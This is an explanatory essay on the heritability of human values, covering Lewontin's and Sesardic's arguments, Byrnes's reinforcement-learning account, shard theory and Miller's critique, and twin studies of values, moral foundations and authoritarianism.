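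In Lewontin's more realistic example, genes affect skin colour, employers discriminate by skin colour, and the discrimination lowers income. In an analysis of variance, this effect would count as heritability of economic success.

Philosophers disagree about whether to call such effects genetic. Ned Block would exclude them from heritability because they work through the world outside the person's body. Lynch and Bourrat object that many effects people readily call genetic work the same way. They imagine children who inherit a liking for the musty smell of books and so surround themselves with books, read more and do better on IQ tests. In both cases a genetic difference changes a child's surroundings, which then change the child. Lynch and Bourrat would call both effects genetic and give up the assumption that genetic effects cannot be altered.

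This makes the terminology consistent, but it leaves open whether anyone can break the link. *Review of intelligence and how to get it* (2010), a critical review of a book by psychologist Richard Nisbett, treats that as the deciding question. It argues that if we cannot easily separate people's educational choices from their inherited dispositions, we do little harm by counting the effect of those choices as genetic when we estimate how far a trait can change. For example, a government can repeal a ban on red-haired pupils, but it would struggle to make bookish and unbookish children read the same amount.

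Genes probably influence values through some routes that are easy to change and others that are hard to change. Teachers who give responsibility to a cautious, rule-abiding girl could rotate the job among all their pupils instead, but it would be much harder to stop her from choosing cautious friends. The heritability of a sense of duty includes both routes and doesn't show how much each contributes.

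### How culture changes heritability

Heritability changes as customs change. Block observes that when only women wore earrings, wearing them was highly heritable, because whether someone wore them correlated with a difference in chromosomes. Heritability fell once men began to wear them too.

In *Cultural Evolution of Genetic Heritability*, Uchiyama, Spicer and Muthukrishna (2020) build a general account on changes of this kind. They start from the idea that people inherit a culture from their society as well as genes from their parents. They describe heritability as "a moving target" because culture makes up so much of the human environment and can change within a generation. In a society that has eliminated lead pollution, for example, researchers will find no correlation between lead exposure and intelligence, because there is too little exposure left to compare. Genes that protect against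 lead will also stop predicting intelligence. Uchiyama and colleagues say that in such cases culture masks the effect of the genes.

In a country where every family, school and newspaper taught the same religion, people would still differ in how devout they were. If genetic differences accounted for half of the variance in devoutness and non-shared environment for the other half, a twin study would find a heritability of 0.50 and no effect of shared environment. It couldn't show how the religion had changed people's values, because none of the twins would have grown up without it.

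Suppose the sample also includes an equally large community next door, with the same spread of scores but an average 20 points lower because it teaches a different creed. The difference between the two averages adds 100 units of variance, which count as shared environment because identical and fraternal twins alike grow up in the same community as their co-twin. In the combined sample, heritability is 50/200, or 0.25, and the estimate for shared environment rises from zero to 0.50, even though nobody's values have changed.

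Heritability therefore tends to rise as culture becomes more uniform. There are exceptions, because a custom that everyone follows can also reduce the effects of genetic differences. For example, fair-skinned people in Australia have a higher risk of skin cancer, and hats and sunscreen reduce that risk. If everyone covered up equally well, differences in habits would no longer affect who gets skin cancer, but skin colour would matter much less too, so heritability could rise or fall.

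Uchiyama and colleagues conclude that behavioural geneticists systematically overestimate heritability because they draw their samples from a narrow range of societies. Those estimates are too high only if they are meant to describe humanity in general. The figure of 0.50 was correct for the country with one religion. *The evolutionary dance between culture, genes, and everything in between* (2022), one of 29 published commentaries on the later journal version, stresses that better measurement of culture could reveal more about genetic effects. A low heritability in a culturally mixed sample would not show that genes are unimportant.

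### Sesardic's reply

Neven Sesardic has spent much of his career answering Lewontin. In the abstract of *Heritability and Causality* (1993), he calls the usual objections to heritability "greatly exaggerated" and adds that they may do even more damage to those who stress the environment. The objections apply to both sides. If a finding about genes holds only for the population and time studied, the same is true of a finding that a certain kind of home makes children more generous.

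Oftedal (2005) weighs the two positions in *Heritability and Genetic Causation* and agrees with Sesardic that a local result can still be about causes. Pressing a key can cause a cursor to move, even though it would do nothing with different wiring or software. Similarly, genetic differences can cause differences in a value, given the homes and schools that now exist. Lewontin was interested in what would happen if those homes and schools changed.

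Sesardic's more practical point is that when we say something can be changed, we mean that it can be changed by methods we have now. *Review of intelligence and how to get it* quotes his comparison with Alzheimer's disease. Doctors call it incurable because no treatment they have can stop it, and it would be odd to object that someone might discover a cure one day. Similarly, it helps a parent very little to hear that some unknown upbringing might transform a child's values, because the parent has to choose among the options available.

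The same review quotes a 1975 book by John Loehlin and two colleagues, who argued that most proposed policies only redistribute environments that already exist. Heritability is most informative about those policies. If a trait is highly heritable, they wrote, "minor fiddling around with environmental factors that already vary widely" is unlikely to achieve much.

Sesardic shows that the more heritable a trait is, the more two groups' surroundings must differ to explain a gap between the groups by surroundings alone. For a gap of one standard deviation, the surroundings must differ by 1.41 standard deviations if heritability is 0.50, and by 2.24 if it is 0.80. He was writing about a dispute over group differences in IQ, but the arithmetic applies to any trait. He makes an exception for any factor that is the same for everyone within each group and differs only between the groups, like the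 soil in Lewontin's two plots.

Sesardic (1998), in *Genes and Malleability*, also criticises arguments that genetic differences are just as easy to remove as environmental ones. There is good reason to agree with him. If some children are kinder because of how their parents raised them, other parents may be able to copy the method. But if the difference is genetic, somebody has to invent an environment that cancels it, as doctors did with the diet for phenylketonuria, and that usually requires knowing how the genes work.

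### How much a better home could do

The square-root calculation applied earlier to religious and political beliefs also gives the size of this limit. Suppose shared environment accounts for 0.10 of the variance in a value, and a child moves from an average home to one that is two standard deviations better on everything that affects that value. If home quality follows a bell curve, only about one home in 44 is that good. The child's expected score rises by 2 × √0.10, or about 0.63 standard deviations. If shared environment accounts for 0.01 of the variance, the rise is 2 × √0.01, or 0.20 standard deviations.

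| Shared-environment share | Expected rise from a home 2 standard deviations better | Chance that the child still ends up below the population average | Improvement in the home needed for a rise of 1 standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.63 | 25% | 3.2 standard deviations |
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 42% | 10 standard deviations |

A rise of 0.63 standard deviations would move a typical child from the middle of the population to above about 74 per cent of it. *Review of intelligence and how to get it* uses the same reasoning to explain a French study of adopted children tested at 14, in which those raised by much better-educated parents had higher IQs. If the home accounts for 15 per cent of the variance at that age, a difference of two standard deviations between homes would produce a gap of about 12 IQ points.

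Sesardic's reply is much stronger if the share is 0.01. A rise of one standard deviation would then require a home ten standard deviations above the average, and no such home exists. Even if the share were 0.10, only about one home in 1,300 would be good enough.

In practice, parents would usually achieve less than these figures suggest, because nobody knows everything that matters. If parents improve only the features that researchers can measure, and those features correlate 0.5 with the full list, a two-standard-deviation improvement raises the expected score by about 0.32 rather than 0.63. The figures are also averages over all children. In the invented country of villages and cities, a move could change a pliable child's outcome by 30 points but would not change an independent child's. The figures also leave out anything parents do that affects each of their children differently.

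Sesardic also thinks that results should carry over to new environments that are similar to the old ones. Oftedal doubts that anyone can reliably judge which environments are similar enough for complex behaviours, because differences that look small might have large effects. This weakens predictions about even fairly ordinary reforms, such as a new way of teaching ethics in schools.

The formula sets no maximum. With a shared-environment share of 0.10, it would predict a rise of more than three standard deviations from a home ten standard deviations better, but no data support using it that far out. The range of existing homes limits the effect. A low shared-environment share is therefore strong evidence against trying to change a value by giving more children the kind of home that some children already have. It doesn't limit what a new kind of upbringing, absent from the sample, or a change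 that reached every home at once could do. Loehlin and his colleagues drew the same lesson from high heritability, concluding that people need to try new ideas about environments. Lewontin's argument gives no reason to expect any particular new idea to work, so whoever proposes one still has to test it.

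## The case that people learn their values from an inherited reward system

Anyone who designs a new kind of upbringing needs some idea of how children come to value things, which neither twin studies nor Lewontin's graphs provide. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* (2023), Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain and AI safety at the Astera Institute, proposes that people learn their values during life but inherit the reward function that determines what they learn.

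The "RL" in his title stands for reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards by trial and error. Byrnes thinks the reward function in people scores thoughts as well as experiences. For example, when a woman called Carol thinks of taking cocaine, what matters is whether the thought appeals to her at that moment. She may find it repellent even if she expects the drug to feel good.

Byrnes also accepts the evidence that Harris and Caplan rely on, and he thinks his theory of learning predicts it. Someone once told him that this evidence proves the theory false. He suspects that people see a conflict because they associate learning by reward with B. F. Skinner's behaviourism, and heritability with the behaviourists' opponents.

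### Two assumptions about parents

Byrnes argues that even if people learn their values through reward, it does not follow that parents can give a child whatever values they like. That conclusion also requires that learning stops when the child grows up and that parents control the child's rewards, and he rejects both assumptions.

Byrnes thinks most patterns of thought and behaviour stay open to revision, because adults keep trying new ones as they move house, change jobs and fall in love. A man who learned to keep quiet at his parents' table may discover at thirty that he loves an argument. Some early learning lasts, such as regional accents and certain phobias. Byrnes also points out how quickly Americans came to accept gay marriage. This supports the claim only to the extent that individuals changed their minds, since part of any such shift comes from younger people replacing older ones.

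A commenter objected that there are so many possible ways to live that people may never get far from where childhood put them, even if nothing holds them there. Byrnes makes a similar concession in his later essay *Heritability*. After some 200,000 hours of life, a young adult has certainly tried being dishonest or vain and kept whatever suited them, but may never have tried needlework or lived in the tiny town of Churubusco, Indiana. Parents can make a lasting difference by introducing a child to something the child would otherwise have missed. On this reasoning, they should have more lasting influence over an unusual creed than over how much a person cares about power or kindness, which everyone tries.

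Byrnes thinks parents have little control over a child's rewards, mainly because they can't see what the child is thinking. He compares the pleasure a child takes in defiant thoughts with the praise parents give for obedience. The pleasure comes exactly when the child has the thought, perhaps 3,000 times a day. Praise might come only a few times a day, parents sometimes give it to a child who has misbehaved in secret, and the child may not even like it.

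The figure of 3,000 defiant thoughts a day is only an illustration. It works out at one every 19 seconds of a 16-hour day, a high rate even for a teenager. If parents praise the child three times a day, each act of praise would have to offset 1,000 of those thoughts. With 100 defiant thoughts a day, it would have to offset about 33. Parents also do much more than praise. They decide where a child lives and influence whom she meets, and a girl who loves her mother may feel a pang at the mere thought of disappointing her, so that her inner rewards reinforce her mother's wishes throughout the day.

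Byrnes compares parents to the opponents of a Go-playing program that learns only from games against hired humans. The opponents affect what the program learns, but it learns to beat them rather than to adopt their wishes or follow their advice. Unlike parents, the people who train an AI system can write its reward function. Byrnes also argues that natural selection is unlikely to have produced children whom parents can mould at will, because the interests of parents and children overlap but also conflict, as the biologist Robert Trivers pointed out in the 1970s.

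### How learning could produce high heritability

Byrnes thinks people inherit different reward functions, and that this is a major reason why adult personalities and preferences are heritable. He gives the example of Alice, whose reward function would make authoritarian ideas appealing to her, but who isn't authoritarian as a child because her sheltered upbringing never exposes her to them. As an adult she meets people and reads books that argue for these ideas, and they appeal to her. An identical twin raised in another family would probably end up with similar views.

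A simple invented model shows how this process could produce both high heritability and weak parental influence. Suppose that when people are 18, the variance of some value is 100. Inherited reward functions account for 40 units, family homes for 30 and everything else for 30. After people leave home, new experience removes a tenth of the home's remaining effect each year. They keep their reward functions, so those 40 units remain, and new events keep the "everything else" share at 30. After 22 years, 0.9²², or about 0.10, of the home's effect is left. Variance is proportional to the square of the effect, so the home's 30 units fall to about 0.3.

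| Share of the home's effect lost each year | Variance due to the home at age 40 | Heritability at 40 | Shared environment at 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 2 per cent | 12 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| 10 per cent | 0.3 | 0.57 | Less than 0.01 |

In the bottom row, parents' influence has almost vanished and heritability has risen, although everyone learned their values from experience. But if adults relearn at 2 per cent a year, the home still matters noticeably at 40. The prediction therefore depends on how fast adults relearn, and Byrnes has no separate measurement of that. His evidence that adults keep learning comes partly from the twin and adoption studies, so those studies can't independently test his account.

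Genes can also affect what people learn without changing their reward functions. Another commenter suggested that a small, weak person has more to fear from aggressive people and wild activities, and so may learn to be more anxious. A twin study would count that anxiety as heritable too.

The reward function may also change during life. In *On the origin of the reward function*, Rigoli (2026) argues that people and animals acquire new rewards. He cites rats that kept working for a signal of sugar water after researchers had linked the sugar water with sickness. He adds that people can adopt an aim by imitating someone who pursues it. If acquired rewards last, parents may be able to change what a child finds rewarding. Similarly, Byrnes argues in *Heritability* that children come to like what the people they admire like, and may come to think it objectively good. But he stresses that the child's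 own brain determines whom the child admires, and that growing children increasingly favour friends and slightly older children over their parents.

### Shard theory

Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student in computer science, and Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher in AI, published a related account called shard theory in 2022. They drew heavily on Byrnes's picture of the brain and hoped that understanding how people acquire values would help researchers give AI systems good ones.

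Shard theory starts from simple inborn reward circuits, such as one that responds to sweetness. Suppose a toddler eats a biscuit at his grandmother's house. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the idea of reaching for the tin, asking nicely or visiting her. Over the years, rewards build up many such tendencies, each active in certain situations. Pope and Turner call these tendencies shards and think a person's values consist of them. The boy may still seek out his grandmother's company long after he has lost interest in biscuits.

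Turner argues in *human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that genes don't directly install a love of family or a fear of death. A child has to learn the concept of death, and the neurons that come to represent it probably differ from person to person, so genes have no predictable place to connect a circuit that would fire whenever someone thinks about death. The same applies to thoughts about cheating on a partner or about another person's status. Genes can connect circuits to the senses, however, because the nerve cells leading from the eye are in predictable places. Turner thinks genes could build a detector for cute faces there and have it trigger a reward.

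Turner doubts that genes locate a concept in the brain by its position relative to other concepts, because the brains of people blind from birth are organised very differently. A circuit wired to the usual place for the concept of a person would miss it in their brains, so it can't explain why blind people care about others. Turner guessed that the chance of genes locating concepts in some other way was under 4 per cent, later raised his guess to 8 per cent, and then cut it to 3.

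Two commenters suggested ways around the obstacle. Jan Kulveit pointed out that animals regulated things like hunger through bodily signals long before they had complex brains. Genes can set goals in terms of those signals and leave the brain to learn which objects satisfy them. Jacob Cannell proposed that a crude inborn detector can pick out the right concept as it forms. He cited imprinting, in which a newly hatched gosling follows the first large moving thing it sees, usually its mother. Both routes depend on learning. Turner's argument makes it unlikely that genes specify abstract values directly, but it gives little reason to think their indirect influence is weak.

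### Miller's critique

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller published a long critique of shard theory in October 2022. He called the theory relatively "blank slate", meaning that it leaves too little to heredity. Pope and Turner accepted some inborn rewards, but this did not reassure him, because even the most radical behaviourists of the 1920s had done the same.

Miller's main evidence was that values are heritable. He cited a 2015 analysis of 2,748 papers on twins, which found that heritability averaged 0.49 across nearly 18,000 traits and that shared environment usually had a negligible effect. Most of those traits aren't values, but Miller argued that personality traits and even addictions reflect what people find rewarding. Extraverts, for example, value company more than introverts do. He also cited a 2019 analysis of animal behaviour, which found an average heritability of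 0.24, with heritability above zero for every type of behaviour studied, from boldness to parenting.

He then argued that heritability changes with age in the opposite direction to what shard theory predicts. If genes set up a few reward circuits before birth and experience shaped everything else, he reasoned, genetic influence should fade as people grow up. Instead, the heritability of intelligence rises from about 0.2 in infancy to about 0.8 in adulthood, and the heritability of helpful behaviour rises between the ages of 2 and 7. Some heritable behaviour, such as voting, appears only in adults. Personality, which is closer to values than intelligence is, fits this argument less well. An analysis that Miller cited found that the heritability of personality falls slightly with age.

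Shard theory also holds that the fine wiring of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, starts out mostly random. Miller replied that genes influence the whole brain. Studies have found heritable differences throughout the cortex, including in how its regions connect and how much insulation surrounds its nerve fibres. He thought Turner's argument about concepts rested on a misunderstanding of evolution. Gene variants that happen to build a more useful brain spread without having to locate anything in the adult brain. If they had to, he wrote, evolution could not have produced spines or retinas either.

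### Which objections hold

Pope was surprised that Miller had read shard theory as a blank-slate theory. Pope had expected genes to explain about half the variance in values. He wrote that shard theory concerns how genes influence values and predicts no particular level of heritability, although it probably rules out extreme genetic determinism. He saw no reason why everyone should inherit the same reward circuits, and noted that breeders could hardly have domesticated foxes if all foxes had the same ones.

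That answers the objection from heritability. Turner gave a good example of why a heritable trait need not be ready-made. Mathematical skill is heritable, but our ancestors faced little pressure to evolve it, so genes probably affect it through general features of how the brain learns. But if shard theory is compatible with almost any heritability, as Pope's answer implies, then finding a heritability of 0.49 does not support it.

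An inherited reward function keeps working throughout life, so its influence should grow as people gain experience. Miller's objection about age assumes the opposite. Pope pointed out that artificial learners show the same pattern, acting at random at first and coming to reflect their reward function only through training. Byrnes added that the reward function itself matures, as when sex drive increases at puberty. That could explain why some heritable differences appear late.

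Byrnes and Turner use "learned from scratch" to mean that genes do not supply the cortex's content, such as how to recognise a dog. They think genes still lay out its large-scale wiring and influence what each region learns easily. Miller's evidence about the cortex is compatible with that, so it does not refute shard theory. But it also suggests that people inherit differences in how they learn, as well as in what they find rewarding, so the reward function is probably only part of what matters. His comparison with spines is weaker, because a spine forms in the same place in everyone and a learned concept may not.

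Another commenter pointed out that low estimates for shared environment don't show that culture has little influence, as Miller had claimed. A twin study within a single culture can't detect that culture's effect, as in the example of the invented country with one religion. The commenter also asked for studies linking particular genetic variants to political, religious or moral values. Miller agreed that there were no very good ones yet.

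In his rejoinder, Miller distinguished two meanings of "blank slate". A theory can be a blank slate about mechanism, if it holds that genes specify little of the brain in advance, or about function, if it explains values without reference to the problems they evolved to solve. He thought shard theory was somewhat blank-slate about mechanism and more clearly so about function. He argued that people often stop inquiring too soon once they have called something "learned". Lungs need oxygen to grow properly, but it would be odd to say they learn their structure from the air. Genes rely on the air being there, and they may similarly rely on every child having carers and rivals.

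This objection about function is the strongest. Anyone can explain a value after the fact by supposing an inborn reward that favours it. To predict which values people will acquire, Byrnes, Pope and Turner would need to list the inborn rewards and describe how they vary between people. Asking what those rewards evolved to do is a sensible way to look for them. Byrnes is trying to identify them. In *Social drives 1* he puts the number of innate drives in the dozens, and in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) he sketches how inborn social reactions might lead to compassion, spite and a sense of justice. But in his 2023 post he said that nobody yet knew what kind of reward function would make defiant thoughts enjoyable.

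### Where the three views disagree

Plomin, Harris and Caplan, Lewontin, and Byrnes can all accept that values are heritable. They disagree about what follows for four questions.

| Question | Plomin, Harris and Caplan | Lewontin | Byrnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the effects of rearing last? | Parents' effects mostly fade, apart from some on religious and political affiliation | It depends on the rearing, and studies cover only the kinds that people already practise | They last when adults have no occasion to relearn, or when parents introduced something the child would otherwise have missed |
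| Can reward override an inherited disposition? | It can control conduct while the rewards continue | Heritability gives no answer, so someone has to try | Occasional rewards from outside usually lose to frequent rewards from within |
| Can a population's average values move? | Harris expects peer groups and culture to move them; the twin evidence leaves the question open | Yes, however heritable the values are | Yes, sometimes quickly, as people copy those they admire and find new options that suit them |
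| Does any of this apply to AI? | They make no claim about it; by analogy, old dispositions might return when training pressure ends | His argument gives no reason to expect human heritability figures to carry over | Learning by reward carries over, but the weakness of parents may not |

Ordinary adoption studies can't easily decide between Plomin and Byrnes, because both expect adopted children to drift away from their adoptive parents' values. They differ more over what would happen if an adult's surroundings kept rewarding what the person had learned at home. Plomin's emphasis on inherited dispositions suggests that the person would conform outwardly without their dispositions changing much. Byrnes's account suggests that what they learned could last, provided their own reward function responded to those rewards.

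## Twin studies of values and moral judgement, and how far to trust them

Most of the twin evidence in this dispute concerns traits other than values. *Beyond culture and the family* brings together all the twin studies of values published by 2020. In most of them, and for most values, identical twins resembled each other more than fraternal twins did. Statistically significant heritability estimates ranged from 24.5 to 85.7 per cent. Shared environment generally had weaker effects, and non-shared environment contributed to every value.

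The lower end of that range is misleading because the range includes only significant estimates, meaning those large enough that chance alone would seldom produce them. It leaves out the values for which studies found little or no genetic influence, and small studies are especially likely to miss modest effects.

Uzefovsky and colleagues tested seven-year-olds in Israel. Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath, in *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations* (2016), questioned German twins aged 7 to 11 and their parents. Everyone read thirty short descriptions of people, such as someone who likes to be in charge, and rated how similar each was to them. Button and colleagues, in a 2011 study that Uzefovsky's team cites, followed religious values from adolescence into young adulthood. The psychologist Timothy Bates studied attitudes to utilitarianism, the view that the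 right act is the one that does the most good overall. Kara-Yakoubian reports in *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking* (2025) that he asked Australian twins how far they cared about everyone's welfare equally, and how willing they were to harm some people for the greater good.

| Study | Twins | Heritability | Shared environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uzefovsky and colleagues | 174 pairs aged 7 | Self-enhancement 47%, conservation 31%, self-transcendence 29%, openness to change 0% | 19% for openness to change, none for the rest |
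| Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath | 399 pairs aged 7–11, with parents | Self-transcendence versus self-enhancement 47%, openness versus conservation 41%, average of eight single values 26% | None for the two dimensions, 8% on average for single values |
| Button and colleagues | Adolescents, followed into young adulthood | Religious values 29%, rising to 41% | 44%, falling to 37% |
| Bates | 439 identical and 627 fraternal twins | Impartial concern for welfare 58%, willingness to harm 42% | Minimal |

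### Children and their parents

Openness to change is the odd result in the Israeli study. Uzefovsky and colleagues suggest that seven-year-olds have little chance to express an inherited taste for independence, because adults control nearly everything they encounter. In the older German children, genes did seem to influence the dimension that runs from openness to conservation. Knafo and Spinath had found the same in *Genetic and environmental influences on girls' and boys' gender-typed and gender-neutral values*, an earlier study of 271 German pairs. (The two German studies share an author, an age range and a questionnaire, so their samples may overlap.)

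Age could explain the difference, but so could chance. The Israeli sample had only 62 identical and 112 fraternal pairs. With correlations of about 0.45 and 0.20, Falconer's equations would give a heritability of 0.50, with a margin of error of roughly 0.5 either way. The researchers got narrower margins by dropping shared environment from the model wherever the data did not clearly require it. This is normal, but it means "none" in the table often indicates that any effect of shared environment was too small for this sample to detect.

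In the same study, children from religious families cared more about conservation values. The researchers took this as a sign that religion promotes those values, since seven-year-olds don't choose how religious their family is. But a religious home should affect both twins, so if it promoted conservation values, the shared-environment estimate for them should have been above zero. It was zero. Either the sample was too small to detect the home's effect, or religious parents passed on some of their tendency towards these values genetically.

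The German study can address this problem better because it includes parents. A parent and child share half of the relevant genes, so genes alone should make their scores correlate at about half the heritability. Heritability averaged 0.26 across the eight values, which implies a correlation of about 0.13. The actual correlations between parents and children averaged about 0.12, so genes alone could account for the resemblance, without any effect of upbringing. In the researchers' full model, the parents' environmental influence accounted for about 1 per cent of the variance.

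This reasoning assumes that the same genes matter at nine and at forty. If only half of the genetic influence carried over, genes would explain about 0.06 of the correlation, and upbringing might explain the other 0.06. Even then, two parents with effects of that size would account for less than 1 per cent of the variance (2 × 0.06² ≈ 0.007).

A better reason to doubt that parents have so little influence is that the researchers left out the questions on tradition, one of the values parents seem most likely to pass on. They did this to spare the children a long questionnaire. According to Uzefovsky and colleagues, twin studies consistently find that shared environment affects religious and traditional values, perhaps because children can see their parents practise them. Observant Jewish children, for example, say a prayer before meals and do without television on the Sabbath.

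The researchers also compared children's values with their parents' own values, which may differ from the values parents try to teach. They cite a 2013 study by Benish-Weisman, Levy and Knafo in which parents distinguished between the two. If a ruthlessly ambitious father successfully raises his children to be kind, this method will show no transmission.

Some teaching may also work on all children. Parents and children both rated benevolence highly and power lowest, and the researchers suggest that parents teach this ranking because societies need it. If nearly all parents do, their teaching could have a large effect on the average child's values but almost none on the differences between children, and twin studies measure only those differences.

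### Religion, honesty and the greater good

Religious values depend much more on the home than the eight values in the German study do. Button and colleagues found that shared environment still accounted for 37 per cent of the variance in religious values in young adulthood, well above the 20 per cent that Plomin gives for religious and political beliefs. As Plomin would expect, genetic influence rose with age and the family's influence fell, but the fall was small. These figures don't show whether it continues later in life.

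Bates found that the shared home had little influence on utilitarian attitudes. He also found that the two parts of utilitarianism, a leaning towards helping strangers and a willingness to sacrifice one person for many, were largely independent genetically. A single utilitarianism score, which had a heritability of 52 per cent, therefore combines two different dispositions.

Loewen, Dawes and colleagues (2013), in *The heritability of moral standards for everyday dishonesty*, asked more than 2,000 Swedish adult twins how acceptable they found various dishonest acts. They attribute much of the variation in the answers to genetic differences. However, the study measured what people condone rather than how they behave, and someone who condemns fare-dodging may still do it.

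### The dispute over moral foundations

Psychologists have argued most about the heritability of moral foundations. According to moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues developed, moral judgement grows out of at least five evolved concerns: care, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity. They call care and fairness "individualising" because they protect individuals, and the other three "binding" because they hold groups together.

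In 2016 the political scientist Kevin Smith and four colleagues published a test of moral foundations theory on Australian twins, whom they had questioned in about 2008 and again in about 2010. They reasoned that if moral foundations are innate dispositions that shape people's politics, the foundations should be heritable and stable over time. They found little evidence that the foundations were heritable or stable.

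Haidt had reviewed an earlier version of the paper for another journal, and he posted his review online in *Are moral foundations heritable?* He accepted the design but objected to the questionnaire. In the first wave, Smith's team had used two questions for each foundation, and Haidt's own team had discarded three of the ten. In a database of 28,596 people, Haidt found that these short scales had an average reliability of 0.53, against 0.74 for the standard six-question scales. Their average correlation with political ideology was also lower, at 0.29 instead of 0.45. Smith's team had measured ideology with 23 questions, so it would have looked more stable and more heritable than moral foundations even if the two were equally so.

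The manuscript's defence of the short scales was that they correlated between 0.73 and 0.88 with longer, four-question versions. Haidt pointed out that each longer version included the two questions from the short one. When he replaced the answers with random digits, he still got a correlation of 0.74. This is about what the overlap alone would produce, because the average of two unrelated numbers correlates at √(2/4), or 0.71, with the average of those two and two other unrelated numbers.

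Haidt's objection is stronger against the finding on stability than against the one on heritability. Testing stability requires good measurement in both waves, but estimating heritability requires it in only one, and in the second wave the team used a 20-question version of the questionnaire that Haidt's group accepts as a minimum. Haidt himself concluded that "nothing" could be learned from the data about stability and "little" about heritability.

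Smith answered some of the criticism in *Study shakes foundation of morals’ role in political ideology*, a news article from the University of Nebraska–Lincoln. He welcomed further tests, but said the results would suggest that moral intuitions come from people's surroundings and experiences, "not evolution". That does not follow, because if evolution had given everyone the same moral foundations, their heritability would be zero, just as the heritability of arm number is low.

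In *Are Moral Intuitions Heritable?*, Smith and Hatemi (2020) instead gave twins moral dilemmas in which someone can harm one person to save several, and found consistent, significant heritability. They also went back to the moral foundations data and deliberately tried to inflate the heritability, for example by discarding questions on which fraternal twins were at least as alike as identical twins. The highest estimates they could get were 0.12 to 0.14 with the ten questions and 0.23 to 0.24 with the twenty. Even then, models with no genetic influence fitted the data just as well.

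The result for dilemmas does not support Haidt's theory, because the dilemmas come from a different theory of moral judgement. It is also unclear which values they measure. Smith and Hatemi mention work by Guy Kahane and colleagues, who found that people's answers to such dilemmas were largely unrelated to their other utilitarian beliefs. Someone may refuse to push a man off a bridge because harming him feels unbearable, and still care a great deal about saving lives.

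Zakharin and Bates (2022) came closest to the result Haidt had predicted. They combined two twin samples totalling 2,020 people and estimated what the scales had in common, which removes much of the measurement error. Heritability was 49 per cent for the individualising concerns and 66 per cent for the binding ones. A further factor, which reflected how much people cared about all the foundations, was 40 per cent heritable. But the theory also implies that each foundation has its own genetic influences, and three of the five showed no significant ones. People may learn the distinction between loyalty and authority, for example, or the short questionnaires may have been too crude to detect a genetic difference.

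The evidence now favours some genetic influence on these two broad kinds of moral concern. It is much weaker for five separately inherited foundations.

### How measurement error changes the answer

Random measurement error lowers both twin correlations. If 70 per cent of the variance in a score is real and 30 per cent is noise, a true heritability of 0.40 will appear as 0.70 × 0.40, or 0.28. The estimate for shared environment shrinks in the same proportion, and the noise is all counted as non-shared environment. Researchers correct for this by dividing the heritability estimate by the reliability of the scale.

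In the German study of children, average reliability was about 0.71, so the average heritability of 0.26 becomes 0.26/0.71, or 0.37. Some values change much more than others:

| Value | Heritability | After correction | Non-shared environment | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Benevolence | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Self-direction | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
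| Conformity | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Stimulation | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Power | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Hedonism | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Security | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

For self-direction, the correction nearly halves the non-shared part, so much of the apparent effect of private experience was probably noise. Security departs from the usual pattern. Its estimated heritability was zero, which the correction cannot raise, and in this sample the children's shared surroundings explained more of their concern for safety than genes did. About 4 per cent of the variance came from their parents and 11 per cent from other things twins had in common.

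Correcting for reliability in the same way narrows the gap between the two sides of the moral foundations dispute. Smith and Hatemi's highest estimate for the longer questionnaire was 0.24. Its scales had an average reliability of 0.71 in Haidt's database, and dividing the estimate by that gives about 0.34. The correction is generous because Smith and Hatemi had already pushed the estimate up and had not kept to the five original scales. The corrected figure is still well below those from Zakharin and Bates.

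These corrections can mislead. The usual measure of reliability is how well answers to different questions agree at a single sitting, so a bad mood that lowers all of a child's answers one afternoon counts as a real difference. Answers also agree less when the questions deliberately cover different sides of a value, and dividing by the measured reliability may then correct for error that isn't there.

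Some errors can make a value look more heritable than it is. Haidt found that some people give nearly everything a high rating when a questionnaire asks how "relevant" various considerations are to right and wrong. If that habit is heritable, it will look like heritable moral concern in a twin study, and it could account for part of the general factor that Zakharin and Bates found. The German team avoided this problem by subtracting each person's average rating from their scores, and the Israeli team used a sorting task, which prevents it.

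### Authoritarianism and the preference for hierarchy

The best evidence that parents pass on something close to a value by non-genetic means comes from a German study of political attitudes by Kandler and colleagues. It covered 1,440 families, with 1,198 complete pairs of twins, 435 other siblings and 2,016 parents. Comparing these relatives allowed the researchers to separate what parents pass on to all their children from what only twins share. They measured right-wing authoritarianism, which combines obedience to authority with attachment to traditional norms, and social dominance orientation, which is a preference for a society where some groups rank above others.

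Genes influenced both. Parents influenced their children's authoritarianism by non-genetic means as well, and there was passive gene–environment correlation. For social dominance, both effects were negligible. The contrast resembles the one between religious values and the rest. Authoritarian parents can hardly avoid showing their children what they think about obedience, whereas a belief that some groups should dominate others may rarely come up at breakfast. (The researchers did not test this explanation.)

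Twins also shared influences that their parents and other siblings did not, and for authoritarianism these were larger in the adult twins than in the adolescents. The researchers called this counterintuitive. It is some evidence against the view that shared influences fade once people leave home, but it doesn't show that parents' influence grows, because this part of the variance excludes what parents pass on. Twins who keep in touch may continue to influence each other or keep the same friends.

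The researchers compared three age groups and did not follow the same people as they grew up, so the results call for some caution. PsyPost's *Family environments shape authoritarian traits differently* also notes that the questionnaires were short and that the model assumed genes and surroundings accounted for the same amounts of variance in the parents' generation as in the children's. That assumption would be wrong if, for example, West and East German parents grew up under more varied political conditions than their children did.

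Older evidence suggests that researchers could easily mistake genetic transmission for upbringing. *Authoritarianism revisited* (1999) compared people raised by biological relatives with adoptees. Features of the family environment correlated with authoritarianism in the first group but not among the adoptees. This is the pattern we would expect from passive gene-environment correlation if the home itself had no effect. It conflicts with the newer German result, though the adoptive homes may have varied too little to reveal an effect. Adoption studies of other political attitudes have more often found some parental influence.

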